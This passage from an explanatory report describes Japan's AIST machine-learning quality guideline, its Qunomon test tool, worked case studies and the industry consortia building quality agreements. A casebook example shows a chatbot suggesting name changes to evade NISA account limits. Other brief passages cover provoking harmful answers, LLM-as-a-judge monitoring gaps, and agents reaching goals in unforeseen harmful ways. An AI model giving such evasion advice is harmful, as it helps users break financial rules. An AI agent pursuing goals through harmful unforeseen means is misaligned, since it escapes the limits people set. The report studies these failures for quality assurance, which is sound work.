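Yoshinao Isobe, the AIST researcher who wrote the Guideline's account of stability techniques, has worked on bounds on a model's error rate that also hold when its weights change slightly. A model is fragile if small weight changes ruin its results, and such changes can occur in practice, for example when engineers compress a model to fit a small device. AIST's tool *WP-GEB-Estimator* (2024) estimates an upper bound on the average error rate across inputs and weight changes. Isobe's *Estimating Generalization Error Bounds for Worst Weight-Perturbed Neural Classifiers* (2024) instead bounds the error rate under the most damaging weight changes.

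Isobe (2025) applied this approach to well-known image classifiers with tens to hundreds of layers, using 1,000 test pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The method first searches for a harmful change. If it finds none, it tries random changes until the results support, with at least 90 per cent confidence, the claim that at most 2 per cent of possible changes are harmful. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, 114 harmless random changes are enough to support this claim for one picture at 90 per cent confidence. Supporting it for all 1,000 pictures at once takes about 456 harmless changes per picture, if one divides the permitted 10 per cent chance of error equally among the pictures.

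The method suits the Guideline because a company can explain how many tests it ran and what they prove. Isobe also considers it effective for judging resistance to deliberate attacks. Its effectiveness there depends on how good the search is, since an attacker will look for the 2 per cent of changes that random testing may miss. The bounds assume that future inputs resemble the test data, which becomes less certain the longer a product is in use.

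### Fairness, privacy and security

Under C-3, a team at AIFL 1 measures the fairness of the output, tries to correct any shortfall and records what remains. At AIFL 2, the team must try several correction methods and, if they are not enough, consider further measures for the operating phase.

The result of a fairness check depends heavily on the measure used, and AIST lists three common ones. Equalised odds requires the model to be right equally often in each group, both for people who should get a favourable decision and for those who should not. Predictive parity requires favourable decisions to be correct equally often in each group. Demographic parity requires the same proportion of each group to receive favourable decisions.

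Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group can complete a degree, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a model admits 80 per cent of the applicants who can and 10 per cent of those who can't, so it satisfies equalised odds. It admits 45 people from the first group and 24 from the second, which violates demographic parity. About 89 per cent of those admitted from the first group can finish, but only 67 per cent of those from the second, which violates predictive parity. AIST mentions a similar dispute over COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, where whether it seemed to treat black prisoners fairly depended on the measure used.

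Developers can correct unfairness during training by adding a second model that predicts a person's sex or race from the first model's output, then training the first model until those predictions fail. After training, they can change or discard decisions the model made with low confidence, on the theory that most discrimination occurs in those decisions.

The main privacy danger is again memorised records, because an attacker may be able to tell from the model's answers whether a certain person's data were in the training set. Methods against overfitting also help here. Developers can also add random noise at each step of training so that no single record has much influence. More noise improves the protection but makes the predictions worse, and AIST knows of no general way to choose the right amount. The noise can also widen existing differences in accuracy between groups, so developers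 who add it may have to repeat their fairness tests.

For security, a team that builds on another company's model should check who supplied it, how they trained it and whether anyone has altered it since. The team can filter suspicious inputs, but AIST advises against relying on filters, because attackers may find ways around them. The team can also withhold details such as the model's confidence scores, which gives attackers less information but makes the system harder to explain to honest users. The requirements for privacy and security are not divided into Levels 1 to 3.

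### The programs around the model

D-1 concerns the ordinary code that trains and runs the model, much of which is usually open-source software without a warranty. Bugs in this code can be unusually hard to notice. The model may adapt to a bug in the training program, so the tests look normal although the quality is lower than it should be. AIST reports that researchers have found such bugs by combining metamorphic tests with statistics. Correcting a bug can also make the model worse if it has adapted to the old behaviour. The team therefore has to test again after updating a library, and sometimes retrain the model or keep the old version.

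Developers often train a model on powerful machines and then run it on a small device that calculates with less precision. This can change the predictions, so AIST wants the final tests to reproduce the device's calculations. If that is too difficult, the team should check on the device itself that any loss of quality is acceptable.

D-2 covers protective software around the model. Attackers often send many inputs to learn how a model reacts, so developers should consider limiting how many inputs a user can send. They should also consider software that looks for attacks or strange behaviour, and they need to keep records of both.

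### Monitoring and updates

Under E-0, the operator records inputs, outputs, and changes to the system and its surroundings. These records help explain accidents and show customers that the system still works. They may also contain personal data, so the team has to decide at the design stage what it may keep.

How well an operator can monitor accuracy depends on how the operator finds out the right answers. A shop can compare its sales forecast with actual sales each evening. When a car's system reads a traffic light, nothing automatically confirms whether the reading was correct, so people have to label a sample of pictures. Where labelling is too expensive or impossible, the operator can only watch the inputs and outputs for signs of trouble.

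The usual sign is concept drift, in which the data change over time and the model's accuracy falls. If the right answers are available, the operator can track the error rate directly. Otherwise, it can compare new inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of values no greater than *x*. A large *D* shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model has become worse. The opposite can happen too. If a competitor opens next door, the shop's sales may fall although the weather and the calendar, its model's inputs, look the same as ever. A test that examines only the inputs will miss this.

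When quality falls, the team usually retrains the model with newer data. A neural network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting), so the team repeats the original tests before releasing an update. AIST notes that people in industry strongly dislike an update that fails on inputs the old model handled correctly, even if average performance improves, and advises deciding in advance how to deal with such cases. The old test data become less representative as the world changes, so Level 3 also requires regularly renewed data.

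Some systems update themselves during operation without anyone inspecting the result. At Level 3, such a system must check its own quality before each update and cancel the update if it finds a serious decline. The operator must also have a way to repair the model offline. Other software can restrict the outputs to a safe range, which limits the damage if a bad update gets through.

### The most hazardous uses

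As with the data, AIST has yet to write the extra requirements for AISL 2 to 4, the levels for the most serious hazards. Both the second and fourth editions leave them to be examined later. A component can reach AISL 2 if its errors could leave someone with a lasting disability, even when a person is watching and able to intervene. Where people could die, the AISL equals the SIL that the company has determined under IEC 61508.

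AIST sets no criteria for AISL 3 and 4. It tells companies to reconsider the design of the whole system so that less depends on the learned component. For AISL 2, a company has only the Level 3 requirements and whatever it takes from functional safety standards. D-1 requires software of the necessary SIL, but this applies to the program code, not to what the model has learned. Following the Guideline is therefore not enough to show that a learned component is safe for uses at AISL 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, deals with the same problem.

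Redesigning the system can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a camera model and a separate distance sensor each miss an obstacle once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only once in 10,000 times. The team could support each component's figure with 299 clean tests instead of testing one component almost 30,000 times. But fog may make both fail at once, and testing them separately does not measure how often that happens. To support the combined figure without assuming independence, the team would again need about 30,000 clean tests, this time of the complete system.

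## The Qunomon test platform and the worked case studies

The Guideline describes what a team should check but not how to check it for a particular product. AIST has published two aids for this. Qunomon is free software that runs tests on models and datasets and sorts the results by the Guideline's internal qualities. The *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) contains forms for recording quality work and worked examples, from driving to house prices. It follows the second edition of the Guideline, so it covers only the older list of internal qualities.

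### One test from start to finish

Each test in Qunomon is a separate package called an AIT (AI system test package), which measures something specific, such as the accuracy of an image classifier. Anyone can write one. Qunomon's *Unit test* explains that the developer writes the program in a notebook, a document that mixes code and comments, and runs the whole notebook to generate the package. The developer then tries the package on sample data before using it in Qunomon.

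Suppose a company wants to check a model that reads traffic lights. Qunomon's user manual, *Execution of quality assessment*, describes the steps. The tester first registers the model as a component and selects the guideline to test it against, then lists the files needed for the test in an inventory. Here, the files are the trained model and a set of labelled test pictures. They stay on the computer that runs Qunomon, so the company doesn't have to send confidential data to anyone.

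Next, the tester fills in a TestDescription, which links an AIT to the files it should use and to one internal quality, here the correctness of the trained model. The tester also sets a pass mark for each number the AIT will produce, for example an accuracy of at least 98 per cent.

After the run, Qunomon displays OK if the results meet every pass mark and NG ("no good") if they miss any. It displays ERR if the test itself broke down, perhaps because of a bug or a file in the wrong format. The tester then selects some of the graphs and pictures for the report and writes an opinion on the result.

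If the model reaches only 96 per cent, the team may retrain it. The tester then copies the TestDescription, selects the new model and runs the test again. Qunomon links the copy to the original and can display both sets of results side by side. At the end, the tester chooses which tests to report and adds a general comment. Qunomon then produces a PDF arranged by the Guideline's qualities.

The person who sets up the tests determines how demanding the report is. Qunomon has no information about how accurate a traffic-light reader needs to be, so a model with 80 per cent accuracy gets an OK if the pass mark is 75. A tester can also lower the pass mark in a copied test, or leave a failed test out of the PDF. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier set its pass marks in advance, as the Guideline requires, should ask for the complete list of tests as well as the report.

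### The available tests

There are 24 ready-made AITs in Qunomon's *List of published AITs*. They fall into four groups:

| Subject | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 10 | Coverage of attribute combinations, evenness, variety, differences between two sets of pictures, suspicious records |
| Image and numerical models | 8 | Accuracy, size of prediction errors, resistance to adversarial examples, surprise adequacy |
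| Language models | 5 | Quality of generated text |
| Problem domain analysis | 1 | A checklist for people to complete |

One of the dataset tests compares training and test data with a measure much like the one from Lanus and colleagues. The list has no tests for the reliability of the surrounding software or for a system in daily use, so a team has to check Groups D and E by other means.

Qunomon has only five tests for language models. Four of them (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr) measure how closely a model's text resembles reference texts, such as a human translation. The fifth, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts a text. None of them checks for harmful answers or for prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, so a chatbot could do well on all five and still give dangerous medical advice. The Japan AI Safety Institute has its own evaluation tool.

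### The assessment sheets

Two Panasonic engineers, Takaaki Namba and Tamao Okamoto, wrote the chapter of the guide that introduces the quality assessment sheets. The development team fills in six of them over the life of a product:

| Sheet | What the team records |
|---|---|
| System requirements | Intended uses, surroundings, performance, limits on use |
| System risks | Each risk, its estimated size, the countermeasure, the safety level required |
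| AI requirements | What the model must recognise, which attributes matter, what the data and model need |
| Dataset | Amount of data for each attribute value, test results, sources and age of the data, checks on labels |
| Model | Settings, training procedure and test results |
| Maintenance | Planned changes and a history of actual ones |

Each sheet builds on an earlier one, so a reader can trace a data requirement back to a risk in the whole system. AIST uses colour to show whether an entry is due at the start of the proof of concept, at its end, when the product is complete or during operation. If the team tries a different model, it starts a new model sheet and keeps the old one, so it still has the results of rejected designs. For ordinary hardware and software, the team uses its existing functional safety documents.

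The chapter's example is an intelligent wheelchair that recognises people and avoids bumping into them. It uses YOLOv3, an existing program that finds 80 kinds of object in pictures, and COCO, a public collection of photographs. The team counted how many of the 82,081 training records were at each level of brightness for each kind of object. Such a count can reveal, for instance, that there are few dark pictures of people. The example ends with this analysis and gives no figures for how reliably the wheelchair detects people.

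The engineers also judge that the AI technology of the time could reach AISL 0.2 at most, which is below the lowest SIL. They advise designers to make the machine safe by other means first and to use AI only for the risks that nothing else can reduce.

### Reading postal codes

The postal-code example goes through most of the Guideline's steps. In AIST's scenario, a post office wants software that reads handwritten digits to sort letters by machine. A misread digit will not injure anyone, so the model needs only AISL 0 for harm to people. But misdirected post can cost a lot of money, so the model needs AISL 1 for economic losses, as well as AIPL 2 for performance. The Level 3 requirements therefore apply.

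The team first lists how pictures of digits differ: four positions in the picture, three sizes, two levels of contrast, three angles and three line thicknesses. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations, not counting differences in handwriting, such as whether the loop of a 9 is closed. A small program can centre each digit before it reaches the model, which makes position irrelevant and leaves 54 combinations.

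The team uses MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of digits from about 250 writers in the United States. The team trains on 60,000 pictures and tests on the other 10,000. The test set includes plenty of small (3,954), medium (4,447) and large (1,598) digits, but the pictures all have high contrast, so nothing in the data represents faint writing.

The trained model reads 99.5 per cent of the test digits correctly. The post office also wants similar performance for every digit, and the model comes close, recognising 98.7 per cent of the sixes and 99.9 per cent of the ones.

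To simulate a change during operation, the team then makes low-contrast copies of the 10,000 test pictures. The model does noticeably worse on these copies. The team retrains it on the 60,000 original training pictures and low-contrast copies of all of them. The bracketed figures in the table are the shares of five-digit American ZIP codes that the model would read correctly if its errors were independent. This calculation is not in the guide.

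| Test pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Normal contrast | 99.20% (96.1%) | 99.40% (97.0%) |
| Low contrast | 97.66% (88.8%) | 99.40% (97.0%) |

A drop of only about 1.5 percentage points means that roughly one faint code in nine contains an error. Retraining reduces this to about one in 33. On low-contrast digits, the number of errors falls from 234 to 60. On normal digits, it falls only from 80 to 60, which could easily be chance, since the guide also gives a score of 99.5 per cent, or 50 errors, for the same pictures before retraining. The retrained model still reads normal digits accurately.

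The team used similar processing to produce the faint digits for training and testing, so the model may do less well on real pencil marks or coloured paper. The post office's requirements also don't set a minimum accuracy, so nobody can tell whether 99.4 per cent is enough.

The example falls well short of Level 3. Level 3 requires a guarantee of stability, but the team only quotes safe distances that other researchers calculated for different networks. Like the other worked examples, this one omits the adequacy of data (B-3), which includes checking the labels. AIST warns that its examples do not quite reach their quality targets because the authors lacked suitable data.

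### Driving

In the longest example, a camera system identifies road conditions and detects objects so that a car can warn its driver of danger. The fictional car maker asks for AISL 4, the highest level. AIST corrects this in footnotes, explaining that the model could never reach that level by itself, so other parts of the car must provide most of the safety and the model's own AISL should be below 1.

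The team compared 13 public datasets and chose BDD100K, which has 100,000 pictures from driving videos. It was the only one with both weather labels and simple boxes drawn around objects. The team sorted the scenes in a sample of about 2,000 pictures by seven attributes. These allowed 54,000 combinations, so the team looked at pairs of values, of which there are 492 (the guide gives 542). The sample had only four pictures of a red light in bright conditions and none of a yellow one. In the larger dataset, the team wanted at least 100 pictures of each important pair, but it had only 27 of fog in a residential area and could find just 21 more.

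Some of the reported improvements are less impressive than they look. The team measured its object detectors by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. One detector, YOLOv4, improved from 62.3 to 72.9 when the team removed all objects that fitted into a square of 30 by 30 pixels. But the team removed them from both the training and test data, so the gain may come largely from an easier test. Removing small objects can also exclude distant pedestrians from the test.

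The team also used surprise adequacy to find and delete unusual training examples, which raised another model's accuracy from 84.5 to about 88.4 per cent. This seems to contradict the Guideline's advice to collect more rare cases. AIST attributes the result to the large number of cars in the data (713,211, compared with 136 trains) and warns that such deletions would normally make a model less robust.

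A test on pictures from another collection, nuImages, is better evidence. YOLOv4 scored 54.6 on nuImages after training on BDD100K and 61.3 after training on nuImages itself, so training on a different collection lowered the score by about seven points. The score for motorcycles fell the most, by about 16 points, partly because BDD100K has a separate label for riders.

Another experiment showed how long thorough testing can take. The team changed one pixel at a time and checked whether YOLOv4 still recognised the object. Testing 340 objects took eight hours on a powerful server, and testing the whole training set would have taken more than three years.

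BDD100K has no label for things lying on the road, so a model trained on it cannot learn to report them. Even a perfect score on the dataset would therefore not have made the system safe. AIST concedes in another footnote that the model will miss its safety goal for this reason.

A robot vehicle for warehouses and factories has a much better design, though AIST gives only its requirements. A laser scanner built to SIL 2 detects obstacles, and the vehicle must stop in time even if the camera model is wrong. The model distinguishes people from objects so that the vehicle can slow down near people and avoid frightening them. Although the vehicle could kill someone, the model needs only AISL 0 for harm to people, and it is allowed to mistake a person for an object in up to 10 per cent of cases.

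### House prices and metal castings

The house-price example uses sales data for 1,460 homes in Iowa and requires AISL 0.2 and AIPL 1. The team closely examined two of the 79 features, living area and exterior quality. More than two thirds of the homes have between 1,001 and 2,000 square feet, and only four have more than 4,000. The team concluded that the data failed on both coverage and uniformity.

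Collecting more data was not possible in the case study. The study mentions excluding the largest houses, which would limit what the model can do, but does not test a restricted version. For a real product, narrowing the range of use would be sensible, because the seller would promise only what the data support.

The team also tried to measure the effect of rare cases. Using 630 houses of average exterior quality and five of fair quality, it got an error of 1.29 on a logarithmic scale. When it replaced the five with 359 houses of good quality, the error fell to 0.91. AIST takes this as evidence that a model needs enough examples of every category. But the second model also learned from 354 more houses and was given a different test, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

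In the last example, a model inspects pump parts for casting defects, with the same required levels as for house prices. It classified 97.9 per cent of 715 test pictures correctly and made 15 mistakes. Overall accuracy does not show how many defective parts the model misses, which is the factory's main concern. If all 15 mistakes were missed defects, the model would have missed 3.3 per cent of the 453 defective parts in the test.

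### Use in industry

The products in AIST's examples are fictional, and their data come mostly from public datasets. Engineers can learn from the examples how to apply the Guideline, but the examples cannot show that products developed with it fail less often in the field. Showing that would require comparing accidents or complaints between similar products made with and without the Guideline.

Engineers from Toyota, Panasonic, Sumitomo Electric and Cyber Creative Institute sat on the task force for the guide. AIST reports that the assessment sheets have been used in various projects but names only the wheelchair, so it is hard to judge how many companies use the sheets routinely.

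Qunomon's makers hope its reports will help quality evaluators and developers understand each other. The collection of tests appears to have grown, since an earlier list lacked two of the current dataset tests. Qunomon's code is on GitHub, where it has five forks, or copies that other users make to change the software. That suggests a small community of outside developers, although a company can run Qunomon without making a fork.

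## The industry consortia: QA4AI and the AI Quality Management Initiative

QA4AI, a Japanese consortium for the quality assurance of AI products, published a guideline on AI quality in May 2019, thirteen months before the first edition of AIST's guideline, according to an AIST timeline (産総研 2025). In 2024 AIST helped found a second consortium, the AI Quality Management Initiative, in which companies share what they have learned and try to agree on how much checking is enough.

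### QA4AI and its guideline

QA4AI divides quality into five axes: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. These cover 49 narrower attributes, according to *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). The guideline also covers particular kinds of product, such as voice interfaces, which Matsu (2022) presents in *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)*. QA4AI has kept revising the guideline. In *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), the testing team at the software company SmartHR, which builds on large language models, cites the April 2025 edition alongside AIST's Guideline.

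QA4AI's guideline lists criteria for judging language models' answers. Citadel AI (2024), a company that sells tools for testing and monitoring AI, classes it as a way to evaluate dialogue before launch using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Asei Sugiyama (杉山 阿聖) of the same company writes in the Initiative's casebook, *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), that some of QA4AI's criteria, such as ethics, are extremely hard to put into numbers, and that no benchmark exists for qualities that matter in only one product. For example, a fortune-telling chatbot should give answers vague enough to allow several readings, but this vagueness would be a fault in almost any other product.

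### The two guidelines side by side

The table pairs each axis with the nearest internal qualities in AIST's fourth edition. The match is rough because it is based on the axes' names. The last column applies each pairing to the same requirement, that a car's camera system must detect pedestrians at night.

| QA4AI axis | Nearest AIST qualities | Pedestrians at night |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | A-1, A-2 and all of Group B | Enough correctly labelled night pictures, in varied weather and streets |
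| Model robustness | All of Group C | A pass mark for night pictures, and stable results despite noise or dirt on the lens |
| System quality | Group D, in part | The car brakes in time even if the camera model misses someone |
| Process agility | Group E, in part | The team can correct a weakness at night quickly and release the update |
| Customer expectation | A-0, in part | Drivers know how far they can rely on the system in the dark |

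The guidelines overlap most on data and models, which AIST divides into nine qualities and QA4AI covers with two axes. AIST also has scales for the required level of safety, performance and fairness, which QA4AI's axes lack. For example, a car maker can look up its AISL to find out how systematically it has to combine conditions such as darkness with rain or snow.

QA4AI gives more prominence than AIST's Guideline to the people around the model. QA4AI's emphasis on process agility favors teams that can release corrections quickly, whereas AIST treats an update mainly as something that could damage quality. Customer expectation matters because a driver who trusts the system too much at night may be in danger even if the model meets its pass mark. Developers following the Guideline consider expectations in their pre-design analysis, but it has no separate quality for what customers believe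 about the finished product.

Both guidelines are meant for companies that make AI products, but JDLA pointed out in 2021 that they deal with the quality a finished product must have for its final users. A client and the start-up it hires to build a model need a narrower agreement on what the start-up promises to deliver. AIST recognises this problem in slides (産総研 2024) showing that the two sides must reach a new agreement at every stage, from the first requirements through the proof of concept and the trial to deployment and maintenance, and sometimes go back a stage. The Initiative has since designed forms for recording these agreements.

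### The AI Quality Management Initiative

The Initiative began on 31 July 2024 as a group of volunteers. Its founding notice, *AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブの設立について* (2024), names 22 people, of whom nineteen worked for sixteen companies, including Toyota, Honda's research arm, Hitachi, Toshiba, Fujitsu and Citadel AI. Two came from AIST, and one from both the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and the Japan AI Safety Institute. Takahiro Toku, then at Daikin, also holds a steering role in QA4AI, according to 徳 (2025) in *QA for the Better*.

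The founders wanted the group to become independent. *AIQMI（AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ）の創設について* (妹尾, 2024) describes a plan to incorporate it in December 2024 and charge for membership from April 2028. Instead, AIST made it one of its own consortia that December. According to the AI Quality Management Initiative's *Consortium* page, it recruited members from February 2025 and started work in April. Seo, its president, wrote in his *Greeting* that it would stay within AIST for the first few years and be free for the time being. At its launch, AIST ran the secretariat under a contract with NEDO, so the state was paying for much of what was meant to become an industry body.

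Each of the three working groups has a chair from industry:

| Group | Chair's employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| WG1 | Hitachi | Follows laws, standards and technology, and makes recommendations to government and standards bodies |
| WG2 | Panasonic | Collects cases, writes guides and helps members with problems they bring in |
| WG3 | IBM Japan | Works out how developers, auditors, insurers and certifiers should cooperate |

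Their common aim is a shared understanding of how much quality work is enough. 妹尾 (2025), in *5th Grand Canvas パネル*, argues that nobody can guarantee an AI product completely and that costs rise steeply as a company gets closer. Some risk of fines, compensation claims and a damaged reputation therefore always remains. If society agreed on what a careful company has to do, companies that had done it could launch products with more confidence, including those that now hold back useful products out of caution. Such an agreement could also protect a company that had done the required minimum but had an accident that more work would have prevented.

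The NEDO contract also pays for a training course, which AIST describes in *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (産総研 2026). Each round is free and takes four full days in Tokyo, with about 21 participants who work with AI. They must read the Guideline beforehand. Lecturers from AIST, the National Institute of Informatics and companies such as Fujitsu, Denso and Hitachi cover safety, fairness, security, privacy, generative AI, standards and regulation, and participants do exercises in groups of seven. Those who attend regularly and participate actively receive a certificate. Three rounds are planned for fiscal 2026, for a total of about 63 people. That is enough to train a specialist in each of several dozen firms, but very few compared with the number of people in Japan who build or buy AI systems.

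### The agreement framework

On 31 March 2026, WG3 published the forms and instructions for a quality agreement in *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026). Companies currently use a different format with each partner, which takes extra time and scatters the information. WG3 hopes that a developer will be able to reuse one set of records with suppliers, insurers and certifiers.

There are two sheets, and the parties share both of them. WG3 suggests dividing the work by role, where the provider is the company that offers the finished product or service:

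| Part | Who writes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements sheet | Developer and provider | What the product does, the rules that apply, inputs, outputs, users and operation |
| Agreement sheet: business requirements | The department that runs the business | What the product must achieve, such as safety or privacy |
| Agreement sheet: functional requirements | Developer and provider | Functions that achieve it, such as a fallback after an error |
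| Agreement sheet: technical requirements | Developer | Test methods, test data, test conditions and numerical targets |

The parties begin with the requirements sheet, where they disclose whether the inputs include personal or confidential data, whether the outputs might contain other people's copyrighted work, whether errors could seriously harm anyone, how often conditions change in use and whether they subcontract any of the work. Their answers determine what they have to agree on. For example, if the inputs include customers' personal data, they must agree on a policy for protecting it.

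They then fill in the agreement sheet from business requirements down to tests. If a developer wants to keep its methods secret, the parties have to discuss which evaluation they will accept as proof. Representatives of the developer, the provider and the user confirm the result. Until then, under WG3's division of work, the user is mostly kept informed and has little part in the drafting, so a buyer with special needs should ask to join earlier.

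Every requirement has two status fields, one for agreement ("Agreed", "Pending" or "Not Applicable") and one for fulfilment ("Fulfilled", "Partly" or "Not yet"). If a car maker wants a detector to score at least 85 per cent on night pictures and the supplier will promise only 80, the requirement stays "Pending", and both sides can see they have a dispute to settle before launch. If the supplier accepts 85 per cent but the model reaches only 82, the requirement is "Agreed" but not "Fulfilled". To mark it "Fulfilled", the supplier has to submit evidence and both sides have to check it. A history records who agreed to what, when, and who changed it later.

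The parties update the sheets after the proof of concept, after the trial, before launch, during operation and whenever they retrain the model. WG3 expects them to break a disputed requirement into smaller ones to find out what they disagree about, but it has no procedure for a lasting deadlock. The product owner or senior management gives final approval, but WG3 does not specify which company they come from when two are involved.

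The status fields also cannot reveal a disagreement that nobody has noticed. WG3's own example, a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, contains several possible ones. The requirements sheet describes a model that finds people, whatever their sex, race or age. On the agreement sheet, the main performance target is an average over five classes of object, so good results for cars could offset poor results for people. The fairness test compares night, season and region, but not sex, race or age. Two companies could mark both requirements "Agreed" and still have different products in mind.

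Some of the targets are also hard to prove by testing. The detector may miss at most 0.5 per cent of important objects. By the usual calculation, the supplier would need to test 598 independent examples without a miss to support this with 95 per cent confidence. The fallback after a false detection must work 100 per cent of the time, which no number of tests can establish.

WG3's second example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company rules. It searches the rules and bases its answers on what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. At least 95 per cent of its citations must match the rules, and it must properly decline at least 99 per cent of questions outside its subject. Fewer than 1 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions may be inappropriate, but the limit for deliberate attempts to provoke such answers is 30 per cent. If each attempt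 succeeded 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried ten times would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company might accept that risk for an internal tool, but the 30 per cent limit would be a poor target for a public chatbot.

WG3 designed the sheets from imagined development projects and concedes that companies will have to work out more detail before using them in business. It planned trials in fiscal 2026 on real or nearly real applications.

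### One model judging another

An agreement about a chatbot depends on someone being able to judge its answers. In the casebook, which WG2 published on 20 April 2026, Sugiyama argues that often nobody can define the right behaviour in advance. Even experts change their standards as they read more answers, which researchers call criteria drift. Sugiyama recommends that experts write down their criteria, revise them as they go and use them to mark a few hundred answers. The developers then have a second language model mark further answers using the same criteria, and check its accuracy against the experts' marks. This method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, lets developers evaluate thousands of answers repeatedly.

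The casebook's example is a chatbot that answers questions about NISA, Japan's tax-free investment accounts, which are limited to one per person. A user asks for help with a comic about someone who tries to get around the investment limit by opening accounts at several banks. The chatbot suggests tricks such as slightly changing the name on an application or using relatives' names. A judge with general instructions to check relevance gives this answer full marks because it does what the user asked.

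Sugiyama then gives the judge the NISA rules and descriptions of two kinds of bad answer: those that suggest forbidden conduct, even in fiction, and those that refuse without an explanation. The judge now scores the same answer zero. When Sugiyama adds the same rules and descriptions to the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot declines, explains why and offers to help with a story about using NISA properly.

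The example shows that a general measure can miss the fault that matters most to a business. It is weaker evidence that the improved judge works, because Sugiyama wrote the new instructions for a known failure and tested them on that same failure. The casebook doesn't report how often the judge agrees with experts on new answers. Even if they usually agree, the judge could still miss bad answers that are rare, just as a model with high overall accuracy can still make errors on snowy scenes. Once the chatbot and the judge follow the same written criteria, both may also miss whatever the experts left out. People therefore need to keep reading some of the answers that the judge approves.

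Time and cost limit the method's use after launch. At ten seconds per answer, a language model judging one at a time can check 8,640 a day, while a large company may log tens of thousands, and judging all of them could double the bill for the service. Sugiyama therefore suggests first checking every answer with simple rules, such as a search for banned words or credit card numbers, and using language models only on the answers these rules flag. The NISA answer contains no card number and perhaps no banned word, so the rules could miss it. Judging a random sample of the remaining answers as well could catch such cases.

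When a chatbot uses other software, the operator needs a record of each step to find the cause of an error. These records can contain private information, such as details of a user's health, so the operator has to decide what to leave out.

### Companies writing their own yardstick

The casebook also contains information from companies that a research institute would struggle to find out. Three unnamed firms describe how they rate risks. One uses frequencies from below 10⁻⁸ to above 10⁻⁴ incidents per device per year, which for a million devices means from less than one incident a century to more than a hundred a year. Another rates frequency only in words, from "inconceivable" to "frequent". Mitsubishi Electric describes how it adapted its existing quality system, for example by reviewing risks about once a week during development and having staff note concerns in a shared risk table.

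These accounts help companies that are starting out, but they also show that the Initiative is still far from a common standard. Firms may differ on which accidents they class as "rare", and the members have not yet published a rule for how much testing a given risk requires.

They also have an interest in the answer, because a demanding standard would raise costs for many of their employers, as it would for the firms on the AIQM committee. Citadel AI sells the kind of automated evaluation that its employee recommends in the casebook, although the advice may still be sound. The launch plan describes WG3 as a place for members to promote their strengths. Seo's diagram of the wider network includes consumer organisations and people affected by AI, but none of the founding members represented them. If the Initiative wants society to accept the remaining risks, it will need the agreement of people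 who bear them and don't sell the products.

Membership is voluntary, so a careless company can stay out. Large buyers could change this by requiring the agreement sheets from their suppliers, much as car makers already impose other quality rules on theirs. That would work best where a buyer knows enough to challenge the supplier's targets, and less well for consumers, who don't negotiate contracts.

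Independent certification would be a stronger check, but in July 2025 Seo listed the lack of a certification system as one reason companies find it hard to take risks with AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) has a group studying how outside bodies could assess AI. In fiscal 2025 it was still working out what to assess and how to design such a system, according to AISI's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*.

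Written agreements may also become harder to draw up as AI systems act more independently. At a summer workshop in August 2026, one group of practitioners concluded that AI now affects so much that people can no longer write down all the constraints it must respect (*AI品質マネジメント 夏合宿 2026 ガバナンスチーム*, 産総研 2026). An agreement sheet can list the forbidden actions that the parties have thought of, but an AI agent may reach its goal in a harmful way that none of them expected.

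## Use in regulation, government guidance and international standards

The Guideline has no legal force, but it gains authority when ministries or standards bodies include its content in their own documents. A government guideline for oil and chemical plants uses the most, adopting almost all of the structure of AIST's first edition. Other Japanese documents reproduce only a table or two figures, or just list the Guideline as a reference. International standards cover many of the same subjects, but that alone doesn't show that they drew on AIST's work.

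### Oil and chemical plants

METI, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare jointly issued the plant guideline. The first edition came out in November 2020, five months after the first edition of AIST's guideline. The second edition, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021), followed in March 2021. Plant operators and experts on safety and AI developed the contents.

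Japan's plants are ageing and short of safety staff. Trials had shown that AI could detect slight abnormalities in sensor data or run distillation equipment more productively. But nobody had an established way to assess the AI's reliability, so few plants went beyond trials. One owner told the ministries that it would trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might not need inspecting anyway. An AI vendor said it struggled to convince owners that its product was reliable.

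AI in a plant may support or replace a safety function, so the owner must also justify its use to managers, safety departments, regulators and sometimes the local community. Some specially certified plants may use their own inspection methods instead of the industry standard, but they must justify those methods to the authorities. One owner said that this made the internal decision to use AI very slow.

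The council adopted AIST's three layers of quality. The top layer is quality in use, which is what the whole system must give its users, and below it are external quality and internal quality. The council also kept the levels for risk avoidance and performance, and all eight internal qualities from the first edition with their requirements. It left out fairness as not applicable. Its risk avoidance scale stops at AISL 1, the highest level for which AIST has written specific requirements.

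The council added guidance on applying the method in plants. A company sets the required level by looking at the safety functions of the whole system. These can include a mechanism that monitors and corrects the AI's output, a separate safety system that works without the AI, and people who judge the output before acting on it. The council also added advice on industrial processes from QA4AI's guideline and a form for recording the assessment.

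The five use cases are predicting pipe wall thickness, inspecting images of pipes, diagnosing worn equipment, detecting early signs of abnormality and optimising operation. The early-warning system, which looks for trouble 20 minutes to a few days ahead, is an example of how the layers fit together, though the levels in this example are provisional.

| Layer | What the early-warning system needs |
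|---|---|
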